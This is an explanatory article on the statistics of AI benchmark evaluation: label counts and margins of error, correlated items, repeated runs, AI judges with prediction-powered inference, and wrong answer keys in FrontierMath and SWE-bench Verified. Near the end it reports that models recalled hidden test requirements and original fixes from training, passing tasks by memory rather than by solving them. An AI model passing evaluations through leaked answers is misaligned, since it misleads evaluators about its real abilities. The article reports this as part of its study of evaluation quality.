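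More money would not quickly produce more people who can do this work. About 216 of the results OpenAI released in October lacked a complete Lean certificate. If each took as long to grade as a First Proof answer, the same thirty mathematicians would need eleven working days to grade them all, assuming they understood all the fields involved.

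## How precise is a score from a given number of labels?

A few hundred labels are enough to measure one model's accuracy to within about three percentage points. Telling two good models apart takes closer to a thousand, and showing that a failure is rare can take tens of thousands.

These figures assume that test items are a random sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats them as drawn from a very large, unseen pool of similar items, so a model's score differs from its true accuracy by chance. In practice, organisers choose items for being hard rather than at random, and the formulas below can't correct for the resulting bias.

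### One model

Suppose a model has true accuracy p, and each item scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An item's score lies 1 − p above the true accuracy with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance, called the variance, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging over n unrelated items divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy, is the square root of the result:

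standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the number of labels, n, is large, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time, and evaluators usually report that distance as the margin of error. If the true accuracy is 90%, a margin of ±3 points requires 1.96² × 0.09 / 0.03², or about 384 labels, and a margin of ±1.5 points requires about 1,537. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n.

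At an illustrative $500 a label, well within the range organisers have advertised for questions, a score precise to ±3 points costs $192,000 and one precise to ±1.5 points costs $768,500. Halving the margin of error therefore roughly quadruples the cost.

A margin of ±3 points is large relative to a good model's error rate. With that margin, a score of 90% is compatible with an error rate anywhere from 7% to 13%, and a model at 13% makes nearly twice as many mistakes as one at 7%.

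### Two models

Most evaluators want to know whether one model is better than another. The comparison needs more labels than a single score, because both scores are uncertain. Evaluators plan such a test by its *power*, the probability that it detects a gap of a given size if the gap is real. A common choice is 80% power with a 5% risk of announcing a gap between equally good models. The number of items is then

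n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / gap²

where v is the variance, on a single item, of the difference between the two models' scores.

If two models have accuracies of 91.5% and 88.5% and each answers its own random sample of items, the variances add, so v is about 2 × 0.09 = 0.18. Detecting the 3-point gap takes about 1,570 items per model, or 3,140 in total, and costs $1.57 million.

The comparison takes far fewer items if both models answer the same ones. Suppose exactly one model is right on 10% of the items. A 3-point gap then means that only the better model is right on 6.5% of items, and only the worse model on 3.5%. On the other 90%, both are right or both are wrong, so the difference is zero. This gives v = 0.10 − 0.03² = 0.099, and about 860 items are enough.

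Pairing helps because some items are hard for every model. If the models are scored on separate samples, one may get more of the hard items by chance, which looks like a difference in ability. Scoring both on the same items removes this kind of luck from the comparison. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the models would differ on about 18% of items and pairing would gain nothing. Pairing helps more when the models are more alike, which is useful to a developer comparing two versions of one model.

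The money saved by pairing depends on where the labels come from. With an answer key, 860 items need 860 labels, which cost $430,000. With expert grading, an expert has to judge both models' answers to each item, so the same comparison takes 1,720 verdicts and costs $860,000.

An expert can label even fewer items if the questions already exist without an answer key, as with questions from real users, and the answers are short enough for a program to compare. Items where both models give the same answer need no label, because the models are either both right or both wrong. In the example, the models differ in correctness on 10% of items and are both wrong on another 5%, so their answers can differ on at most 15%. An expert would need to label at most about 130 of the 860 items. The labels would show which model is better, but not how good either one is.

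Miller uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how scores can mislead when read without their margins of error. Dreadnought wins two of three tests, by 3.1 points on 164 programming tasks (margin of error about 4.1) and by 2.7 points on 2,500 multilingual maths questions (about 3.4). Galleon wins the third, by 2.5 points on 5,000 maths problems (about 1.3). Only Galleon's lead is larger than its margin of error, so it is the only one distinguishable from luck.

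Under slightly different assumptions from those above, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500, but FrontierMath falls short of that standard, with 338 problems across all four tiers on Epoch AI's list since the June 2026 corrections. If two models differed in correctness on 10% of those problems, the smallest gap that could be reliably detected with the whole set would be about five points.

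### Related items

A hundred questions can contain much less information than a hundred independent ones. If ten questions concern the same passage of text, a model that misunderstands the passage may get all ten wrong. Survey statisticians have a formula for the *effective sample size*, the number of unrelated items that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

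Here m is the number of items in each group, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between a model's results on two items from the same group. Grouping doesn't reduce precision when ρ is 0, but when ρ is 1, each group counts as a single item.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems that a program generates from templates. A small open maths model answered the problems, and ρ was 0.74. By the formula, 100 problems from 10 templates give a score only as precise as one from 13 unrelated problems. Qiu drew many such samples, and their scores had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 different templates. The usual 95% interval contained the true score for only 51% of the 10-template samples.

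Programming tasks were much less closely related. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 software repositories, and ρ was typically below 0.04, so even 40 tasks from just two repositories were worth about 26 chosen at random. Reading tests also vary in how closely their questions are related. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error, so those questions are worth roughly a thousand unrelated ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, allowing for the grouping raised the standard error by only 10%.

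If ten variations on one idea by the same specialist are as closely related as Qiu's templates, they give only as much precision as 1.3 independent questions. It is therefore better to pay ten specialists for one question each, even at a considerably higher price. An organiser can also estimate ρ in advance, without new labels, from older models' results on the same test. On SWE-bench Verified, results from three earlier systems were enough to predict how much precision a typical new system's score would lose when the tasks came from only a few repositories.

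### Repeated runs

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, with different prompts and settings. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much between runs with the same set-up.

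Evaluators can reduce this noise by running the model several times and averaging, and Epoch AI notes that they usually run tests like GPQA-Diamond 8 to 32 times. Miller shows what this can and can't achieve by splitting the variance of a score into two parts:

variance = (variation between items + noise within items / K) / n

Increasing K, the number of runs, reduces the noise within items but not the variation between items. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, the noise from one run is twice as large as the variation between items. Two runs then cut the total variance by a third and four runs by half, but even infinitely many runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, which is what tripling the number of items would do. Repeated runs help much less if the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same question.

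Miller also calculates how repeated runs affect comparisons between models on a test of 198 questions, the number in GPQA-Diamond. With one run per model, the smallest gap the test can reliably detect is 13.2 points, and with ten runs it is 7.5 points. The extra runs take more computing time but need no more labels if there is an answer key. If experts grade the answers, they have ten times as many to grade, and the money is usually better spent on new questions.

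An evaluator who counts ten runs on 198 questions as 1,980 independent questions will report a margin that is too small. Lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its choices are, doesn't make the score more precise. At temperature zero the model gives its most likely answer every time, which removes the noise between runs but increases the variation between items. The model now always succeeds on an item it used to get right 60% of the time, and always fails on one it used to get right 40% of the time. In Miller's example, where the chances of success are evenly spread, the total variance of a single run stays exactly the same, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

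### More items or more graders?

Human graders also add noise, which an evaluator can average out by having K people judge each of n answers. If the budget covers a fixed number of verdicts, n × K, the error from grader noise is the same however the evaluator splits the budget, but the error from variation between items shrinks only when n grows. One grader per item therefore gives the most precise average score. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise reports that rankings based on n documents with one rating each were consistently more stable than rankings based on half as many documents with two ratings each.

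The calculation changes when items themselves cost money. If writing an item costs w and each verdict costs g, the most precise score for a given budget comes from

K = √((w / g) × (graders' noise / variation between items))

In EuroExec, the test of business questions, two experts' scores for general quality had a correlation of 0.29, which implies that the variance from noise was about 2.4 times the real variance between answers. At that noise level, if a question costs ten times as much as a verdict, the best number of graders per question is about five.

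*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, studies this trade-off in more detail for questions on which people legitimately disagree. It mainly uses a simulator fitted to five sets of real ratings, such as whether a social media comment is toxic or a chatbot conversation is safe. The simulator generates answers from a human crowd and two models. Model A answers exactly as the crowd would, and model B does the same with some random noise added. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would show A to be the better model, testing totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 ratings per item.

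The best split depended mainly on how the models were scored. When a model only had to match the majority's answer, one or two ratings per item worked best on four of the five datasets. The toxicity data required 2,500 ratings, one for each of 2,500 comments. The exception was a set of job-related tweets with twelve possible answers, where 100 ratings per tweet worked best, presumably because a majority is harder to identify among so many options.

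When a model had to reproduce the whole spread of human opinion, many ratings per item worked better. If 60% of people consider a comment toxic, a single rating gives almost no information about that percentage. On the toxicity data, 1,000 ratings were enough for this task, with 120 per comment.

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for a wider audience, concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often insufficient and that reliable results often need more than ten. That advice is sound for measuring the spread of opinion, but not for measuring accuracy, where the study's own results mostly favour more items rather than more raters per item. An evaluator grading mathematical proofs or drug interactions cares whether the answer is right, and needs extra graders mainly to catch each other's mistakes.

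The leanest design, with 1,000 ratings at 120 per comment, also covers only about eight comments. Eight simulated comments can represent the rest reasonably well because the simulator draws all comments from the same fitted distribution, but eight real comments could easily miss whole categories of abuse. Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommendations on newly collected ratings, because their lab could not afford enough of them.

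Their simulator also treated every rating as independent, but real raters usually judge many items, and a strict rater makes a whole batch of comments look more toxic. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the exercise by resampling real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. On the toxicity data, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed to separate the models on accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. It was still best to collect one rating per comment. Ratings by the same person are related, much like questions about the same passage, and an evaluator who ignores this will again overestimate the precision of the result.

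### Small tests and near-perfect scores

The standard margin of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages over many independent items follow a bell curve. Tests for frontier models often have too few items for the theorem to apply, because labels are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, mention a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million.

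Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, for models whose true accuracy they knew, and counted how often each kind of interval contained that accuracy. The standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. The worst errors happen for scores near 0% and 100%, where the estimated standard error shrinks towards zero. For example, a model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly gets an interval of 100% ± 0, as if its accuracy were known exactly.

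The fourth tier of FrontierMath has 43 problems. Two are public, and Epoch AI normally bases its scores on the other 41. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 41. The standard interval around that score runs from 92.8% to 102.3%, even though a score cannot exceed 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The *Wilson interval* contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising, with the standard error calculated from each candidate accuracy rather than from the score. The Bayesian interval comes from treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then updating on the results. For a score of 40 out of 41, the Wilson interval runs from 87.4% to 99.6% and the Bayesian one from 87.4% to 99.4%. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval contains the true accuracy at least as often as its confidence level states,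 but it is usually wider than necessary.

On such a small test, even a large lead may be luck. Suppose two equally good models are tested, and exactly one of them solves each of five problems. The chance that the same model solves all five is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With six problems it is 3.1%. This test could therefore show that a rival was worse than GPT-6 Astra only if the rival solved at most 34 of the 41 problems, or 83%. Once the leading models all score above that, the tier can't rank them, however carefully the evaluator calculates the interval.

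First Proof is smaller still. The best system in the October round solved nine of ten problems, which gives a Wilson interval of 60% to 98%. Another ten problems of the same kind could plausibly have produced a much lower score.

### Rare failures

Safety claims often depend on events that did not happen during a test. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

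(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a model gives no dangerous medical advice in 300 test conversations, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. This follows from the *rule of three*, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n when no failures appear in n trials. A service that holds a million such conversations a day could still give dangerous advice up to about 10,000 times a day.

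The same arithmetic applies to claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and 20 failed attempts are too few to support such a claim. A model that fails at a hacking task in all 20 attempts could still have a success rate as high as 14%. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

To show that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 trials, an evaluator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At $500 a label, that costs $15 million. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials. Showing that a new safeguard has cut failures from 1% to 0.5% is also expensive, requiring nearly 4,700 trials for each version at the same statistical power as before.

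How the evaluator chooses the trials matters as much as how many there are. Three hundred prompts made by rewording ten originals may provide little more information than the ten originals. The rule also applies only to the conditions of the test, so a lack of failures on ordinary requests is weak evidence of how the model will behave when someone deliberately searches for a prompt that makes it fail. Testing with hostile prompts helps find failures, but the failure rate it produces is not the rate ordinary users would experience.

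Every "no failure" result is also a label, and it can be wrong. If graders miss half of all failures, 300 trials with no recorded failures rule out only failure rates above about 2%, twice the 1% that the rule of three gives. Few evaluators could pay experts to read 30,000 outputs, so claims about very rare failures usually depend on automatic graders and on how many failures those graders miss.

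## How many labels can AI judges save?

An AI judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of gold labels an evaluator needs, and it usually saves much less. This limit applies when experts label a random sample of answers. Evaluators can save more if the judge is clearly more accurate than the model, or if they choose well which answers the experts label.

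### Correcting a judge's mistakes

Even an accurate judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose every question on a test has two possible answers, and the judge grades a model by answering each question itself and checking whether the model agrees. The judge answers 80% of the questions correctly. Model A gets all of those right plus another 5%, and model B gets all of A's right plus another 5%, so A's true score is 85% and B's is 90%. Whenever either model is wrong, the judge is wrong too, and with only two options they give the same answer. The models therefore disagree with the judge only on the questions they get right and the judge gets wrong, which are 5% of the test for A and 10% for B. The judge marks those answers wrong, so it scores A at 95% and B at 90%, even though B is the better model.

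Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge always reverses the order of models that improve on it in this way. Real models' mistakes overlap less neatly. When Llama 3 70B, which scores 79% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, graded the ten leading models of July 2024, its ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed.

A high rate of agreement with experts does not rule this out. A judge that agrees with the truth 95% of the time could overrate one model by five points and underrate another by five, so its ranking would be sure to be correct only for gaps of more than ten points. To rank two models three points apart using only the judge's labels, an evaluator would need agreement above 98.5% for both.

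The usual remedy is *prediction-powered inference*. The judge scores a large number of answers, experts label a small random sample, and the evaluator uses the sample to estimate the judge's error and subtract it:

corrected score = judge's average over N answers − (judge's average − experts' average) over n labelled answers

Suppose the judge passes 92% of 10,000 answers. On another 400 answers, the judge passes 93% and the experts pass 88%. The judge's pass rate is five points too high, so the corrected score for the 10,000 answers is 87%.

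This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, but it can be less precise than the experts' labels alone. A judge that errs as often as the model does adds about as much noise as it removes. Evaluators therefore give the judge a weight, λ (lambda):

corrected score = experts' average + λ × (judge's average over N answers − judge's average over n labelled answers)

With λ = 1 this is the previous formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The difference in brackets indicates whether the labelled sample was unusually easy or hard. In the example, the judge passed slightly more of the labelled answers than of the others, so the sample was probably a little easy, and the experts' 88% should come down. The more reliable the judge, the larger the best λ. With the best λ, the result is never less precise than the experts' labels alone.

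### The factor-of-two limit

The *sample efficiency factor* is how many times more gold labels an evaluator would need to reach the same precision without the judge. If the number of judge verdicts is unlimited, it is

factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.33, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 5.3. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method can do better with randomly drawn labels and no assumptions about the judge's errors.

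They then show that ρ² cannot exceed one half, and the factor cannot exceed two, if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the tested model's answers. Such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, so it can't reliably identify the model's mistakes.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. If the judge catches every wrong answer, all its mistakes are rejections of right ones. Out of 100 answers it rejects 20, of which ten are wrong, so a rejected answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. Its approvals are always correct, though, so ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. If the judge catches only half of the wrong answers, it rejects ten answers, of which five are wrong, and the factor falls to just under 1.25. A judge that approves everything would also be right 90% of the time, but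 it would save no labels.

A margin of three points requires 384 labels without a judge, about 213 with the judge that catches every wrong answer, and about 308 with the judge that catches half. At the illustrative $500 a label, these cost $192,000, $106,500 and $154,000 respectively.

Having the judge grade more answers soon brings little further saving in gold labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a formula for planning such studies. Under this formula, however many answers the judge grades, the study still needs at least (1 − ρ²) times as many human reviews as it would without a judge. With the better of the two judges, an evaluator needs 257 gold labels if the judge grades 1,000 answers, 217 if it grades 10,000, and 213 if it grades infinitely many.

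The proof also contains a slightly tighter limit of twice the model's accuracy. With a judge of this kind, the factor is at most 1.8 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 1.2 for one that is right 60% of the time. If the model is strictly better than the judge, as in the example with two-option questions, the factor is at most 1.125, and the evaluator still needs about 341 of the 384 labels.

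When failures are rare, the limit can apply even to an excellent judge. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000, and a judge catches every case but also flags 1% of the harmless conversations. The judge is right 99% of the time, which is less often than the model is safe (99.9%). It raises about ten false alarms for every real failure, and using it reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of only 1.1.

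The method also requires many more items than labels. If an expert writes each question together with its answer key, as for FrontierMath, the judge has no unlabelled questions to work on. Judges can save labels mainly where items are plentiful and verdicts are scarce, as with questions from real users. The judge must also be cheap. At PaperBench's $66 per attempt, grading 1,000 attempts would cost $66,000, on top of the cost of producing them.

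### How much judges save in practice

Dorner and colleagues checked their limit on models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, they replaced the answer key with the judge's own answers and used the measured correlation to calculate the largest factor by which the judge could reduce the number of labels needed. The factor stayed below two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B, and in many cases it was far lower.

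They also used MT-Bench, in which experts choose the better of two chatbot answers to the same prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it. They note that earlier studies using such corrections rarely found gains in effective sample size above 50%, and never found one of 100%.

Newer measurements are mostly no better. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B classify news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. They combined the models' output with a few hundred human judgments to estimate, for example, how the share of hate speech differs between websites. Dividing the error without the AI output by the error with it, and squaring the result, gives factors between about 1.2 and 1.6. When they gave the models' plain verdicts full weight, all three models made the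 estimates for comments and protests less precise than human labels alone. These are classification tasks rather than hard problems, so the results don't show how well the same models would judge a stronger one.

AI judges seem to save even fewer labels on matters of preference. On LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that an AI judge agreed with 68% of the votes. If each side wins about half the time, adding the judge would make the votes as useful as about 1.16 times as many, which would narrow the margin of error by 7%. The site could use a much larger improvement. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026, based on the votes on mathematics, the top model could have ranked anywhere from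 first to twenty-ninth.

A judge can also be too lenient to help much. *The RAT* (2026) added verdicts from GPT-4o mini to 200 human-labelled samples from a system that looks up documents before answering. The judge recognised most successes but also marked many failures as successes. According to the paper, such a judge can add annotations without making the result much more certain.

*Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis* (2026) is the closest test of judges at the frontier. In it, a model judged whether a copy of itself was better at recognising fraudulent emails when given aids such as a memory or worked examples. Across the Gemini, GPT and Qwen families, the judge's choice matched the gold labels 48% of the time, no better than chance. When the judge compared its own answers with those of a much stronger model, its choice matched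 the gold labels only 25% of the time, because it tended to prefer its own answers. A judge that is reliably wrong is still informative, since the correction can give it a negative weight, but the evaluator needs gold labels to find out that it is wrong.

### Using a better judge

The limit assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as giving one. If checking is easier than solving, a judge can be more accurate than the model it evaluates, even when both are the same model. Developers can also train a specialised judge if they have enough labelled examples, or use a leading model to judge small, cheap ones.

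Dorner and colleagues extend their limit to this case. If the judge makes at least ε (epsilon) times as many mistakes as the model, the factor is at most 2/ε. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the factor is therefore at most four, but it may be well below that. For example, if the model is right 90% of the time and the judge 95%, and the judge catches every wrong answer, the factor is 2.7, so about 142 labels are needed instead of 384.

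Evaluators can also combine several judges. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a method for dividing a budget between judges of different price and quality, shifting from cheap judges to more accurate ones as the budget grows. The method had lower error than existing ones on several evaluation tasks. But combining judges can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than a factor of two only if the combination makes fewer mistakes than the tested model, which is unlikely if the judges all tend to get the same questions wrong.

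Asking the judge for a probability instead of a verdict helps a little. A judge that rates an answer 55% likely to be right gives the evaluator more information than one that just passes it. On MMLU, using probabilities raised the factor whenever Llama 3.1 405B was the judge, though it stayed below two when Llama judged the stronger Claude 3.5. Wang and Li found that keeping the probabilities saved between 6% and 12% of the human labels for news sentences and protest reports, and between 0% and 6% for online comments. Evaluators should generally keep the probabilities, since they take no extra expert time.

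### Choosing which answers to label

The factor-of-two limit applies to labels drawn at random, but some labels are more informative than others. Suppose again that the model and the judge are each right 90% of the time, and that the judge catches nine out of ten wrong answers. Half of the answers it rejects are wrong, compared with about 1% of those it approves. An evaluator who labels answers at random needs about 234 labels. If the evaluator splits the labels evenly between rejected and approved answers, and weights the results by each group's true share, the standard formula gives about 138, which is 2.8 times fewer than without the judge.

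This figure is optimistic, though. The evaluator would label only 69 approved answers and expect to find about one mistake among them. Even if the experts found none, the error rate among approved answers could still be as high as about 4% by the rule of three, more than the intended margin of three points. With a judge that catches only half of the wrong answers, the best division of labels would reduce the number needed from 308 to about 280.

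Most published schemes save less, because they group answers by topic or type rather than by the judge's verdict. Kim considers giving more human reviews to the types of question on which the judge is less reliable. If ρ² is 0.8 on one half of the questions and 0.3 on the other, the best split needs 94 reviews and an even split needs about 101. The saving reached 12.9% when the judge was good at one type and almost useless at the other. A bad split can add more reviews than the best split saves, and in one of Kim's examples it needs 195 for the same precision. When Dorner and colleagues divided MMLU into its 57 subjects and had GPT-4 judge two stronger models, the factor stayed below two in every subject.

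Some researchers have human annotators label the items about which the AI judge is least sure. *Large Language Model Hacking*, a 2025 study of AI text annotation, describes this method and a more elaborate one, in which a second program predicts where the judge will be wrong. Annotators who see only the doubtful items never discover the judge's confident mistakes, so the more elaborate method randomly chooses 10% of the items they label.

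Sargent and colleagues prove that some of this random sampling has to continue unless the judge is perfect, though a better judge reduces the amount needed. They study websites such as LMArena, which choose the next pair of models to compare based on earlier votes. In their simulations, the method cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 53% at the same precision. Part of this saving came from favouring comparisons that are cheap to run, so the evaluator doesn't necessarily need 53% fewer labels.

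### Assuming something about the judge's errors

If an evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, they would need no new gold labels. Suppose the judge is known to reject 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If it rejects 13.5% of a model's answers, the model's error rate must be 10%, since 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5%. The evaluator could make this estimate as precise as needed by collecting more verdicts from the judge.

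Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, show that the factor in this ideal case is

factor = 1 + (judge's labels / gold labels) × ρ²

With 100 gold labels and 10,000 verdicts from the judge that catches half of the wrong answers, this comes to about 21.

But nobody knows the judge's error rates exactly, and small mistakes in estimating them matter. If the judge in the example rejects 4% of right answers rather than 5%, the model's true error rate is 11%, not 10%, and collecting more verdicts from the judge won't reveal the difference. When a model rarely fails, how often the judge wrongly rejects right answers matters most, because nearly all the answers it grades are right.

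Shen and colleagues therefore assume only that the judge's error rates lie within certain bounds, which they estimate from the gold labels. Their method then finds the model error rate that best fits all the labels while keeping the judge's error rates within those bounds. The estimate may be slightly biased, but it varies less from sample to sample, which makes the method useful when labels are few. The average squared error was up to 9% lower than with other methods. When they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence, it was up to about 30% lower, equivalent to having roughly 43% more labels.

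In these tests, the judge was much stronger than the model. For example, Llama 3.3 70B judged whether answers from Alpaca 7B, a small model from 2023, were safe. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest. The method could still help at the frontier, but the bounds would be wide because they come from the same few labels. An evaluator could get tighter bounds from an older model's answers, but a judge's error rates can change from one model to the next, especially when the new model is better than the judge.

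### When gold labels are very few, or there are none

If there are very few labels, an AI judge that doubles their effective number still leaves very few. For the best system in First Proof's October round, a judge that made the ten verdicts as informative as twenty would narrow the interval only from 60–98% to about 70–97%. The judge would also need many similar research problems to work on, and the organisers had only ten.

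Without gold labels, an evaluator can't estimate the judge's error and so can't correct for it. If a judge approves 70% of a model's answers to questions that no expert can settle, the true share of right answers could be anything from none to all of them. Assuming that the judge is right 90% of the time would narrow this to between 60% and 80%, but the evaluator would need gold labels to confirm that assumption. Error rates measured on easier questions would probably be too low, because the judge is most likely to miss a mistake or reject a right answer it can't evaluate when the questions are hardest.

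## What if the answer key is wrong?

Once a model is more accurate than the answer key, most of the answers the key marks wrong are in fact right. Audits in 2026 found faults in a large share of the tests that developers use to compare their best models. In FrontierMath, they found faults in 42% of the problems.

### The arithmetic of key errors

Suppose an answer key is right on 95% of items and a model on 98%, and their errors are independent. Then the model is right and the key wrong on 4.9% of items (0.98 × 0.05), the reverse is true on 1.9% (0.95 × 0.02), and both are wrong on 0.1%. If each item has many possible answers, two wrong answers will nearly always differ, so the model and key disagree on about 6.9% of items. The model is right in about seven in ten of those disagreements.

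The same key does much less harm to a weaker model, because most of that model's failures are real.

| Model's true accuracy | Score against the key | Share of disagreements that are the key's fault |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.0% | 17% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 49% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 71% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83% |

If a is the model's accuracy and e is the key's error rate, then

measured score = a × (1 − e)

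If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, even a perfect model scores only 95%. Gaps between models also shrink to 95% of their true size. This barely affects the gaps, but the wrong answers in the key distort error rates a lot. A model that is right 99% of the time makes half as many mistakes as one that is right 98% of the time, yet their measured failure rates are 5.9% and 6.9%. On yes-or-no questions, a wrong answer always matches a wrong key, so gaps shrink to 1 − 2e of their true size, where e is the share of wrong answers in the key.

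Buying more labels of the same quality does not correct the score. With 1,000 items, the 98% model's score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. With 10,000 items, the margin would fall to 0.5 points, but the score would still be 4.9 points too low.

Independent errors matter less to an evaluator who only wants to rank models. A wrong key marks every correct answer as wrong, so the item no longer distinguishes between the models and might as well be deleted. If 30% of the keys were wrong, the paired comparison that needed 860 items to detect a 3-point gap would need about 1,240.

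Real errors are often not independent, though. A model can make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key and be marked correct. A key can also penalise one model's habits. *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a test whose key listed "$5" and whose grading program rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". A model that always writes the cents would lose every such item, while a rival might lose none. In one comparison in the article, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top after the researchers revised the test.

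Tests for frontier models also tend to accumulate wrong answer keys, because their organisers keep the questions that models fail. If 3% of the 70,000 submissions to Humanity's Last Exam had wrong keys that no model matched, all 2,100 would have passed the automatic filter and made up 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached human reviewers. The reviewers had only a few minutes for each question, so they would probably have missed many of these errors.

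### FrontierMath

Epoch AI greatly underestimated the number of errors in its own test. Before the audit, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* put the known uncorrected errors at 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. Models had solved 57% of the problems by then, and Epoch AI concluded that about 20% were probably out of their reach.

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The institute believed most of the flags were valid, but held back new scores until people had checked them. By 12 June, according to its change log, it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Those 147 problems were 42% of the whole test, which originally had 350. The hardest tier had faults in 38% of its problems, compared with 43% in the first three tiers.

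Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical, and reports that correcting them raised scores across the board but left the rankings similar. We would expect roughly this result if the errors were independent of the models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected version with 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on the fourth.

The errors therefore mattered little for choosing between models, but they could have badly misled anyone who used the old scores to judge how much mathematics was still beyond AI. When Epoch AI made its estimate, 43% of the problems were unsolved, and almost as large a share of the test later turned out to be faulty. Some of the faulty problems may have been among the solved ones, but wrong answer keys probably explain a good part of the apparent difficulty.

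### Coding tests

Coding benchmarks use hidden software tests as the answer key. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix reported bugs in open-source software. To build it, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks in 2024, with three people judging each one independently, and kept the best 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers looked at each task, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In most of these, the hidden tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One task's tests look for a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function another name. Another task's tests check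 for fixes to three bugs, though its description covers only one of them.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model struggled with, where one would expect faulty answer keys to be more common. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole test, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. Even so, it is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10% for the full set, given in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

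If nobody could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so they would have had almost no room to improve. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not specify. The model noted in its written reasoning that the parameter might have appeared in a later version of the software, which it had evidently learned in training. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recall details of original fixes or task descriptions. A faulty key therefore lowers scores and also favors models that have already seen the answer, because they are the most likely to pass a task with a hidden requirement that nobody could guess.

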